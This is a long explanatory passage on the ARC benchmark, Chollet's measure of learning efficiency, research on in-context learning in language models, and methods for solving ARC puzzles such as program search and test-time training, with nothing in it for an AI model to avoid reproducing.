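ARC tested the argument in a way that developers couldn't easily prepare for. In the first public competition, in 2020, no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, while the winner scored about 20%. *ARC-AGI-2* puts the increase in the scale of language models between 2020 and early 2024 at more than 10,000 times. Over the same period, the best score from any kind of system rose only to about 34%.

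Language models alone did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that their scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. If scale alone enabled models to handle new tasks, scores should have climbed much further. The small gain was the best evidence for Chollet's side at the time.

GPT-4o's score is only part of the evidence. ARC Prize tested three leading models with the same basic prompt in 2024, before models that reason at length were widely available.

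| Model | Public evaluation puzzles | Semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly three times as many hidden puzzles as GPT-4o. With only 100 hidden puzzles, a difference of a point or two could be chance, but chance would not easily produce one this large. Scores therefore rose somewhat more than "0% to 5%" suggests. Still, a rise from 0% to 14% is small for such an increase in scale, and 14% is far below the 60% that the average online worker scored on the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts.

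The models also worked under conditions that would have made the puzzles harder for a person. They received the grids as text, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 20 seconds per puzzle, while people spent minutes. In 2024 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a larger system around GPT-4o and reported 72% on a held-out selection of the training puzzles, on which people score 85%. Those puzzles are easier, so the result is not directly comparable with the scores in the table. But it suggests that the low scores were partly due to how people were using the models, as does the jump that o3 made at the end of 2024.

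### Can anyone compute the formula?

Nobody has calculated *I* for a real system, and nobody could do so exactly, because no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a given result. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. The formula also requires a list of all the tasks in the scope and every possible course of practice for each. Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical, and refers to a "computable approximation" of the whole formula.

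A less obvious difficulty is deciding when to start counting experience. A language model has read a large part of the internet before it sees a puzzle. That reading counts as prior knowledge if counting starts when the puzzle arrives, but as experience if it starts when the weights were still random. The choice changes the result because *E* includes every repetition that a slow learner needed, while *P* includes only what it ended up knowing. In the card-game example, the slow learner's 700 bits of practice added 7.0 to *E*. Had the practice come before counting started, it would have added only 0.7 to *P*, and *GD* would also have been lower because less of the solution would be left to write. The same problem arises in deciding whether a person's childhood counts as prior knowledge or experience.

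Chollet replies that he offers the definition as a guide, not as the only correct one. For practical purposes, he recommends a simpler comparison between systems that start with similar prior knowledge, on tasks both can learn, to see which needs less experience to reach the same level of skill.

The first ARC only partly followed this recipe. Every solver gets the same few examples of each puzzle, which fixes the experience within a task, but the score is the share of puzzles solved. Chollet listed this as a weakness and would have preferred a test where the solver could keep asking for new examples and the score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to that by counting moves against a human baseline.

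The definition also treats skill as the average result over every situation the task could produce, but an ARC puzzle normally has a single test grid. Beger and colleagues therefore set several kinds of test for each puzzle.

Another of the controls has failed. Chollet wanted puzzles for which practice data would be hard to produce, but the winners of the 2025 competition produced it in bulk. Their score is therefore a weaker measure of efficiency than he intended.

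### Whose prior knowledge?

To compare systems that start with similar knowledge, a test designer needs a list of what people start with. Chollet uses core knowledge, but he acknowledges weaknesses in ARC, including that psychologists haven't settled which notions are inborn and that the puzzles may not capture them correctly. Lake and colleagues avoided the issue by requiring only that the notions be present before the task begins. That position is safer, but a test designer can't use it to decide which knowledge to allow.

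Someone could also object to using people as the standard. People are very good at finding a short route through all the points on a small map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. A system that efficiently learns tasks people find unnatural would get little or no credit under a human-centred scope.

Chollet accepts this, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method beats any other when the results are averaged over every possible problem. Any learner must therefore make assumptions about its world, and someone has to choose which world to consider. He chooses the human world because it is the only one researchers know how to assess.

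This is a reasonable defence of a human-centred test, but the objection still limits what we can conclude from it. A low ARC score means that a system learns inefficiently on tasks built around certain human assumptions, not that it would learn inefficiently everywhere. This limit may not matter for many practical purposes.

### Does fitting data rule out a general procedure?

The comparison with a look-up table is the weakest step in the argument against networks. Training fits a network to examples, but the network can learn to do more than store them. There are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A program that copied the answer to the most similar stored pair would almost always be wrong. A network that reliably adds new pairs must have learned something closer to a procedure for addition, even though gradient descent only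 reduced its errors on examples.

The same could happen with learning itself. If developers train a network on many small tasks, each with a few examples, memorising every task becomes difficult, and a general method for inferring rules from examples may fit the training data better. Chollet's formula does not rule this out. In his own example of the points on a line, the program that gets the third point right is a small look-up table, which is evidence against a simple contrast between fitting and generalising.

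Defenders of the argument can answer that a learned procedure may work only within the range of its training. A network that adds ten-digit numbers may fail on eleven-digit ones, whereas the rule that children learn works for numbers of any length. Likewise, a network trained on many tasks may have a method that works only on similar tasks. Chollet reasonably demanded that anyone who claims more measure how far a network's abilities extend beyond its training and what its developers foresaw. Such measurement requires experiments, and their results were mixed from the start. GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles when it was simply asked to, but it could often learn a simpler new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

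## Do language models learn a new task from the examples in a prompt?

Chollet argues that training data can make a network skilled at familiar tasks but can't give it the ability to learn new ones. The main opposing claim is that enough training on varied text also produces that ability. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI made this claim in the title of their paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. With its weights fixed, GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, the text it has to continue. Researchers call this in-context learning.

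It isn't obvious why predicting text should teach a network to learn. Meta-learning is a clearer case, because developers deliberately train networks to learn.

### Learning in two loops

Meta-learning puts one learning process inside another. The inner loop learns a single small task from a few examples, and the outer loop changes the network so that the inner loop does better on the next task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes a well-known version, MAML, which searches for starting weights from which one or a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn any task in a family.

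One round of MAML training runs like this:

1. The program picks several tasks at random, each with a few practice examples and some separate test examples.
2. For each task *i*, it copies the shared starting weights *θ* and takes a step on the practice examples: *θᵢ* = *θ* − *α* × (slope of task *i*'s practice loss at *θ*).
3. It measures the loss of each adapted copy on that task's test examples.
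4. It discards the copies and moves the shared start: new *θ* = old *θ* − *β* × (slope of the summed test losses with respect to the old *θ*).

The learning rates are *α* and *β*. The slope in the last step is taken with respect to the starting weights, not the adapted copies, so the program has to calculate how a small change in the starting weights would have changed the result of the inner step. The final starting weights need not be good for any task, as long as a short step from them can reach good weights for each task.

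Finn and colleagues tested this on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and position, and the network had to draw the whole wave after seeing five or ten points. An ordinary network trained on all the waves adapted badly, because different waves have different outputs for the same input. The MAML network came close to the right curve after one step, even when all the points lay in one half of the range. On Omniglot, it picked the right character out of twenty 95.8% of the time, but this was on the easier version of the test, which mixes alphabets and includes rotated characters.

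MAML changes the weights for every new task. A network can also run the inner loop without changing its weights, by reading the examples in order and keeping the information it needs in its internal activity. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 this way, with training on text as the outer loop and reading a prompt as the inner loop. Nobody designed GPT-3's training tasks, but web pages contain word lists with translations, quizzes with answers and columns of sums. A network predicts the next word on such a page better if it works out the pattern from the lines above.

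### What GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues tested it with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually between 10 and 100.

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 77% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
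| Removing stray symbols from between a word's letters | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples did little for trivia, because sample questions don't contain the answer to the next one. They helped a great deal with the stray-symbol task. Dozens of examples made no difference on reversed words, a task that a person understands from two. One likely reason is that GPT-3 received text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words, rather than as individual letters.

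Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples in its prompt or only recognised one that it had learned during training. The question remained after far stronger models replaced GPT-3, and researchers have answered part of it by looking inside the models.

### From copying to rules

Language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads. At each position in the text, a head searches the earlier positions for particular features and copies information from those that match.

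*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a simple circuit made of attention heads. Suppose a story mentions someone called Varn Tolip, and "Varn" comes up again later. An early head marks each token with the token before it, so "Tolip" is marked as coming after "Varn". At the second "Varn", an induction head finds the token with that mark and makes "Tolip" the likely next word. This works even for names that never occurred in training. In small models, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just as the model gets much better at using earlier text, and that removing them damages this ability. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational.

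Copying can't explain how a model completes "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", because the right word has not appeared yet. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over many lists like this one and combined the averages into a single vector, or list of numbers. When they added this vector to the model's internal state and gave it a new word with no examples, it often produced the opposite. Similar vectors made it name capitals or translate words, so a few examples can be reduced to a compact signal for one task. But the model could already do most of these tasks, and switching on an existing ability is closer to recognition than to learning. The model also doesn't steadily improve this signal as it reads. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language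 models*, found that the kind of task could be decoded throughout a prompt, but the representation that carries over to another copy of the model appeared only at certain tokens.

A model has less to recognise in a task made of arbitrary words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used three-word sequences in which the last word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). After "lamp river lamp" and "cloud seven cloud", the continuation of "pen tiger" is "pen". Psychologists have used the same rules with seven-month-old infants. Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, got 95% of these problems right after two examples.

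The researchers traced the computation through three groups of heads:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and replace them with something like a variable. In "lamp river lamp", the last word becomes "A", whatever the word is.
2. Heads in the middle layers do for variables what induction heads do for words. The earlier examples ended in A, so they predict A.
3. Heads in the later layers look up which word is A in the unfinished example, and output "pen".

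To test this, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but played the role of A in one prompt and B in the other. When they copied the output of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, the model's preference moved towards the answer required by the first prompt's rule. Disabling these heads reduced the probability of the right answer to zero much faster than disabling other heads in the same layers. The middle group of heads barely overlapped with ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13) but overlapped heavily with the heads that produce function vectors (0.82).

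This is good evidence that a language model can apply a rule to words it has no reason to associate. But the rule is very simple, and repetition is common in text. The variables also kept some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about its form, as it also does for people.

### Is it inference, or hidden gradient descent?

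Two theories try to say what in-context learning is in general.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that every document has some hidden character, such as its topic and format. They call it a concept. To predict text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far, and examples in a prompt are evidence about it:

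P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts *c* of P(answer | prompt, *c*) × P(*c* | prompt)

Suppose that lists of loosely related words are twenty times as common in the training text as lists of opposites, and that each pair in the prompt has a probability of 0.5 in a list of opposites and 0.05 in a list of related words. The chance that the prompt is a list of opposites is then 33% after one pair, 83% after two and 98% after three. Three examples are enough because the model had already learned both kinds of list in training.

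Xie and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions this process finds the right concept, even though a string of unrelated examples looks unlike an ordinary document. Small networks trained on artificial text of this kind behaved as the theory predicts. But the theory covers only concepts that the training text contained, because a concept that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however many examples the prompt includes. This limit matters less if the concepts are general, since one like "the last word repeats the first" applies to any words.

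Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) made a different proposal in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Take the network with one weight, whose output is *w* times its input, and start it at *w* = 0. For examples with inputs *xᵢ* and answers *yᵢ*, one step on the summed squared error gives *w* = 2*η* × Σ *yᵢxᵢ*. The prediction for a new input *x* is therefore

2*η* × Σ *yᵢ* × (*xᵢ* × *x*)

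An attention head can calculate the prediction that one step of gradient descent would produce, without changing any of the language model's weights. It compares the new input with each example's input, multiplies that example's answer by the result, and adds up the products. For a model that predicts *w* times the input, with *w* starting at 0, take one example (input 2, answer 6), a learning rate of 0.05 and a new input of 5. The attention head calculates 0.1 × 6 × 10 = 6, where 0.1 is twice the learning rate and 10 is the product of the two inputs. Gradient descent would move *w* to 1.2 and also predict 6. The right answer is 15, and further layers can act as further steps towards it.

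Small transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained on problems of this sort learned almost exactly this calculation, and deeper ones learned an improved version. However, the problems were linear, the attention was simplified, and the networks trained on nothing else. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a real language model and found that they respond differently to the order of the examples. For large models, the idea is still an analogy. It is compatible with the Bayesian account, because a procedure that resembles gradient descent could be one way of approximating the inference.

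### Recognising a task or learning it

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested what the examples contribute by replacing their correct labels with random ones. Across twelve models and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. It fell further when the examples had the wrong kind of text or no labels. For these tasks, the models could already do things like judge a review, and the examples mostly showed them the kind of question and the possible answers.

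That result shows that the models did not need the labels, but they may still have been able to learn from them. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used 16 datasets to separate recognising a familiar task from learning a new one. With random labels, models could only recognise the task. To test learning, the researchers replaced labels like "positive" with meaningless symbols, used consistently, so that a model had to infer each symbol's meaning from the examples. Even small models could recognise tasks, and increasing model size or adding examples helped little. The ability to learn tasks emerged in larger models and improved with more examples. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence on size in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. When they swapped the labels, so that good reviews counted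 as negative, small models still gave the usual labels while the largest followed the examples.

Large models learn in context, at least in the sense that examples in a prompt can override what they learned in training. But they could already tell good reviews from bad before seeing the examples, even if the labels are new.

### A language with fewer than 200 speakers

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested language models on Kalamang, a language the models could hardly have seen in training. Fewer than 200 people in eastern Indonesia speak it, and very little of it is on the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, they gave the models parts of a linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how much their short letter sequences overlapped with those in a reference translation.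 The best model, Claude 2, scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. Tanzer, who had learned from the same material, scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with the whole book in its prompt, translated about as well as he did.

The book contains many translated example sentences as well as explanations of grammar, and Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. Nearly all the benefit for translation came from the example sentences, and they found no good evidence that the models could use the explanations. Prior knowledge also affected the translations. With the full book, or with only its explanations, Gemini translated the personal name "Camat" as "District Officer", the word's meaning in Indonesian.

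The critique weakens the claim about grammar books more than the claim about few-shot learning. The models did learn some Kalamang from a modest number of examples. They seem to have gained much less from written rules, the reverse of what one might expect from a system trained on text.

### Training on tasks that keep changing

In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) asked whether the right training could teach a standard neural network to combine newly learned words as people do. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples in an invented language, where "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" meant a green one, and adding "fep" after a word meant showing its circle three times. They then interpreted new combinations correctly 81% of the time.

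The network was a small transformer. Each of its 100,000 training episodes used a different invented language, so it couldn't rely on word meanings from earlier episodes and had to learn to work them out from the study examples. At test time, with its weights fixed, it was right 82% of the time when its answers were sampled in proportion to their probability. It also made some of the mistakes that people make, such as mapping each word to one circle, but this resemblance is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into the training answers. On standard tests of combining words, the method failed completely on longer outputs and more complex sentence structures than those in its training.

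Varied practice seems to be the important factor. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules, with one example per problem. They tested whether a network had formed an abstract variable by changing its internal state at the last word of the example from "this is A" to "this is B". They then counted how often the network switched to the answer that the other rule would give.

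| What varied in training | Little variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% switched | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens always in the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

All the networks in the last row, including those that had formed no variable, did almost perfectly on ordinary test problems. If a token always appears as A in training, a network can memorise this and ignore the rule. Networks trained this way with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

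Built-in structure mattered much less. Removing features of the transformer that looked useful for handling variables left the switching rate between about 90% and 100%, and even a plain network with no attention showed the same signs. In these experiments, the data were enough to produce the symbol-handling machinery that, on an older view, a network needs from the start. But the networks needed tens of thousands of training problems to learn a pattern that infants detect after a few minutes of listening. They also used a different method from Llama's for the final steps, so two models with the same ability may not work alike inside.

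A model trained on varied tasks from one family may still do poorly on tasks outside it. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained three small language models on computer-generated puzzles in the ARC style. The best solved 54.4% of new puzzles from families it had trained on, but at most 3.5% of the original ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles, which are also harder. A model trained on small grids scored 68.5% on small grids and 24.3% on large ones, even though the rules were the same.

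Extra examples did not always help these models either. Going from one example to four raised the scores of two models, from 36.7% to 51.9% and from 20.1% to 30.6%, but lowered the third's from 43.6% to 23.4%. Another example gives a model more evidence about the rule, as it would a person, but also several hundred more numbers to process. The model that got worse had the shortest limit on input text.

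### Learning from long documents

By 2026 researchers were testing whether language models could learn from much more than a few examples. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 bodies of material that experts invented, altered or took from obscure sources, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual of a new product. A model gets the material, about 10,000 tokens on average, and has to use it to solve the tasks, 1,899 in all. Dou and colleagues call this context learning, to distinguish it from picking up a simple pattern from examples. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so what it remembered from training was not much help.

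Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. More reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. In one task, the manual for a drone delivery system required an airspace request before any flight, and a user demanded an emergency launch with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the invented command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request.

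These scores are less bad than they look, because a task has about 17 requirements on average and an answer fails if it misses one. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements would pass only 24% of the time. Many failures also involved wrong formatting, which has little to do with learning. The main results compare models only with one another, so they don't show how far models fall short of a person reading the same manual.

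Most of the requirements in CL-bench are stated explicitly, so it is not mainly a test of finding unstated rules. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements to their origin in the task or its material and found that 71.6% were explicit statements, while only 2% came from implicit examples. In the same paper, twelve methods for helping models use the material gave limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt.

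The part of CL-bench closest to few-shot learning asks models to discover patterns in experimental data, observations or simulated environments. Models found this part the hardest, with an average score of 11.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 31.1% on experimental data but 16.8% on observational records. Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models, so the exact figures are out of date, but scores on newer tests with other material are still low. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses group chats, scattered notes and activity logs, and the best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of its tasks. Models often lost track of who was who in a group chat, and the length of the material did not explain the failures well. On *CLBench-V*, which adds images, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

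## How can a system adapt itself to a single puzzle?

A language model that works only from its prompt uses the same weights for every puzzle. Most of the systems that have won the ARC competitions do extra computation for each puzzle. Some search for a short program that reproduces the examples, and others train a network on the examples for a few minutes before it answers. The invented puzzle from the first section, in which the largest grey shape turns red, is small enough to work through with each method.

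### Searching for a program

Program search starts from a library of primitives, small grid operations that a programmer writes in advance. This puzzle needs only a few: one that splits a grid into shapes, several that pick out a shape, and one that recolours it. The intended rule is then a single line:

```
recolour(grid, largest(shapes(grid)), red)
```

The search builds programs by combining primitives, shortest first. It runs each program on the example inputs and rejects any whose outputs differ from the example outputs in even one cell.

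| Candidate program | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn every shape red | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Turn the rightmost shape red | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Turn shapes of five or more cells red | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Turn the leftmost shape red | Right | Right | Right |
| Turn the largest shape red | Right | Right | Right |

Two programs pass, and they are equally long, so a preference for short programs doesn't choose between them. Coincidences like "leftmost" are common. Each example has three shapes, so a wrong way of picking a shape has about a one-in-three chance of picking the red one, and a one-in-27 chance of doing so in all three examples. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a language for writing puzzle rules that has 50 ways of picking a shape. With that many, about two wrong ones would fit the three examples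 by luck. A fourth example would reduce the expected number to about 0.6. These estimates are rough because the ways of picking are not independent. Large shapes, for example, also tend to be wide and tall.

Nguyen and Trinh generate puzzles and keep only those for which the closest rival rules fail on at least two of the six pairs. The invented puzzle would not qualify because the rival rule "leftmost" fails only on the test.

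The library also determines which rules are short. Without a primitive for "largest", the program would have to count the cells in every shape, sort the shapes by size and take the first. A programmer who includes "largest" has already supplied part of the answer.

The main difficulty is the number of combinations. With 100 primitives that run one after another, a system can build a million programs of three steps, ten billion of five and 10¹⁶ of eight. A computer that tests a million programs a second would finish the three-step programs in one second, the five-step ones in about three hours and the eight-step ones in more than 300 years. Nguyen and Trinh's language shows the same growth. Its first version, where a rule picks a shape, changes its outline and draws the result, allows 129,600 programs. Allowing one or two further changes to the outline raises the number to 88.4 million.

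A search can save time by merging programs that do the same thing, such as flipping a grid twice and leaving it alone. Nguyen and Trinh examined 89,600 candidate rules, all written differently, and rejected about 35,000 because each behaved like another rule, in most cases after a rotation or reflection. Merging helps a good deal, but the number of programs still multiplies with every added step.

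Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed under the name icecuber, won the first public competition in 2020 with a search of this kind. He wrote the grid operations by hand, and his program tried short combinations of them. It solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about a more recent symbolic solver, describes exhaustive search with a limit on program length as the dominant approach from 2020 to 2022. The limit made the search feasible but excluded rules that needed longer programs, and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine several rules.

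### Improving programs step by step

An evolutionary search keeps a pool of programs instead of listing every possible one. It scores each program by how close its outputs come to the example outputs, makes small changes to the better ones and repeats. On the largest-shape puzzle, a program that leaves the grid unchanged gets 15 cells wrong across the three examples. "Turn every shape red" gets 12 wrong, "turn shapes of five or more cells red" gets four wrong, and "turn the largest shape red" gets none wrong. A search could plausibly reach the answer along this path, improving at each step.

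The same score can also mislead. The program "Turn the rightmost shape red" gets 21 cells wrong, which is worse than doing nothing, yet changing "rightmost" to "leftmost" makes it fit perfectly. A search that kept only its few best-scoring programs would discard it, so the pool has to stay varied.

AlexNot (2026) is an evolutionary solver with no neural network. It looks for programs that compress the examples, meaning short programs that leave few errors to correct. Pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search toward promising steps, and the search ends with a weighted set of possible answers. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. Each task takes 30 seconds of processor time and costs $0.000035. The winner of the 2025 competition spent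 about $0.20 per task, over 5,000 times as much.

Case and Danger describe their score as on par with the top three of 2025. That comparison is generous because their score comes from public tasks, which anyone developing a solver can look at, while those teams were scored on private tasks.

They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They conclude that the two kinds of system do better together than either does alone. The size of the gain depends on which NVARC score is used for comparison. NVARC scored 24.03% in the 2025 final, but Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96% for the model its team later released, which makes the gain less than three points. Scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC set-up had a standard deviation of about two points. If the two systems had solved unrelated sets of puzzles,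 they should have reached between 34% and 38% together. AlexNot therefore probably solves mostly puzzles that NVARC can solve too, although sharing two attempts between the systems also lowers the combined score.

A language model can replace random changes with informed ones. Redwood Research's 2024 solver had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the examples. Jeremy Berman's system also had a commercial model revise its best attempts over several rounds. It scored 53.6% on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the best result on the public leaderboard at the end of the 2024 competition, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*. A later version, which uses a newer model and evolves plain English instructions such as "find the shape with the most cells and turn it red" instead of code, scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

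Eric Pang's system evolves Python programs and saves useful pieces as new library functions. If it wrote a function for "largest" on one puzzle, it could use that function as a single step on the next, which shortens the programs it has to find. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* reports that the system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, trains its language model on its own search attempts to make the model better at writing programs. It solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

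The starting programs seem to matter a lot in a genetic search. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver in which a language model writes the first programs and a genetic search improves them. When its developers started the search from random programs instead, it found none that fitted all the examples of a task. They changed this control's set-up during development, so it is only weak evidence.

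ARC Prize (2025) uses the term "refinement loop" for any method that repeatedly makes a candidate solution slightly better using a feedback signal. For a program, the signal is how well it reproduces the examples. In the largest-shape puzzle, this signal stops being useful too early, because once the loop reaches "leftmost", the program already reproduces every example.

### Training on the puzzle itself

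Refinement can also change a network's weights. Test-time training treats a puzzle's examples as a tiny training set and starts by making practice problems from them. In the largest-shape puzzle, the software hides the third output, shows the network the first two pairs and the third input, and trains it to produce the hidden grid. It then does the same with each of the other outputs.

Hiding each of the three outputs in turn, putting the remaining two pairs in either order and applying eight rotations and reflections gives 48 practice problems. Replacing grey and red with any two of the nine non-blank colours raises the total to 3,456. These copies add no new evidence, since they all come from the same three pairs, and using them assumes that a rule still holds when the whole puzzle is rotated, reflected or recoloured.

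That assumption helps here. The red shape is furthest to the right in the mirrored copies, and at the top or bottom in some of the rotated ones. "Leftmost" is correct in only a quarter of the orientations, while "largest" is correct in all of them, so the training should favour "largest". This isn't guaranteed, because every practice problem still shows two complete pairs, from which the network could infer which side counts in that copy. The network needs this ability for puzzles where direction matters, such as ones in which objects fall downwards.

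The software then runs gradient descent on the practice problems. It usually leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, a technique known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A network stores most of its weights in large tables. For a table *W*, LoRA uses

*W* + *A* × *B*

where *A* is tall and narrow, *B* is short and wide, and only *A* and *B* change. If *W* has 2,500 rows and 2,500 columns, it holds 6.25 million weights. With the width of 256 that NVARC uses, *A* and *B* together hold 1.28 million. After the puzzle, the software discards both and starts the next puzzle from the original *W*.

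The adapted network writes its answer one cell at a time, giving a probability to each possible colour. For the test input of the largest-shape puzzle, the first cell stays grey if the rule is "largest" and turns red if the rule is "leftmost". Suppose the network gives grey 70% and red 30%, and is almost certain of every later cell once the first is chosen. Always choosing the most likely colour would produce only the "largest" grid, and random sampling would keep producing the same two grids.

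The ARChitects, who won the 2024 competition, instead used a depth-first search that follows every continuation whose overall probability stays above a minimum. With a minimum of 10%, it would find both grids and could never return more than ten, because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 100%.

To rank the candidates, the program shows the network the puzzle in several orientations, rotated or mirrored, and multiplies the probabilities the network gives each candidate. If the "largest" grid gets 70%, 60%, 80% and 50% in four orientations, its product is 0.168. If the "leftmost" grid gets 25%, 35%, 10% and 45%, its product is 0.004. A low probability in any orientation lowers a candidate's product, which filters out answers that scored well only because the network reads a grid row by row from the top left. The team submits the two candidates with the highest products.

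The first successful competition entries to fine-tune a network on each puzzle came in 2023. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) at MIT then examined which parts of the method matter. Test-time training made their fine-tuned network up to six times as accurate. By removing one part at a time, which is called ablation, they found that the method needs earlier fine-tuning on similar puzzles, practice problems with the right format and the transformed copies, and a separate training run for each puzzle. A model with eight billion weights solved 53% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles this way.

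The first requirement limits what the result shows about learning from few examples. The three pairs adapt a network that has already been trained on a great many ARC-style puzzles, and the method works much worse without that earlier training.

The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024. Another team, MindsAI, also used test-time training and reached 55.5%, but did not publish its code and so could not win a prize. The best score before that competition was 33%.

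### Writing the rule or drawing the answer

A program search produces an explicit rule and then runs it, an approach researchers call induction. A network trained at test time, such as the ARChitects', outputs the answer grid directly without producing a rule, which is called transduction.

A program can be checked against the examples, and it applies its rule exactly every time it runs. If `largest` is correct, it works on a grid of any size. A network that draws the grid could follow the right rule and still fail the puzzle by leaving one cell of the large shape grey. But induction only works if a person or system can write the rule as code. Many ARC puzzles rely on ideas that are easy to see but hard to define, such as removing the "noise" from a picture or continuing a partly hidden pattern.

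Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) at Cornell compared the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They had a language model write new puzzle-generating programs based on a set of seed programs. They then trained one network to write programs that solve the puzzles and another to predict the answers directly. The networks had the same design and trained on the same problems, but they solved quite different puzzles. The one that wrote programs did better on exact calculation and on combining several concepts, while the other did better on fuzzier visual puzzles.

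Because a system gets two attempts, it can use one for each method. When Akyürek and colleagues added program-writing solvers to their system, its score on the public evaluation puzzles rose from 53% to 61.9%, close to the 60.2% that online workers averaged with two attempts. Hidden tasks were harder, and a joint team from MIT and Cornell scored 47.5% on 100 semi-private tasks.

A program can pass the examples and still be wrong, as "leftmost" shows. But if its output matches the drawn grid, the answer is more likely to be correct, and if the two differ, the solver can submit both.

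### Very small networks

The networks above start each puzzle with billions of weights, most of them trained on text. Other researchers have removed nearly all of this prior training.

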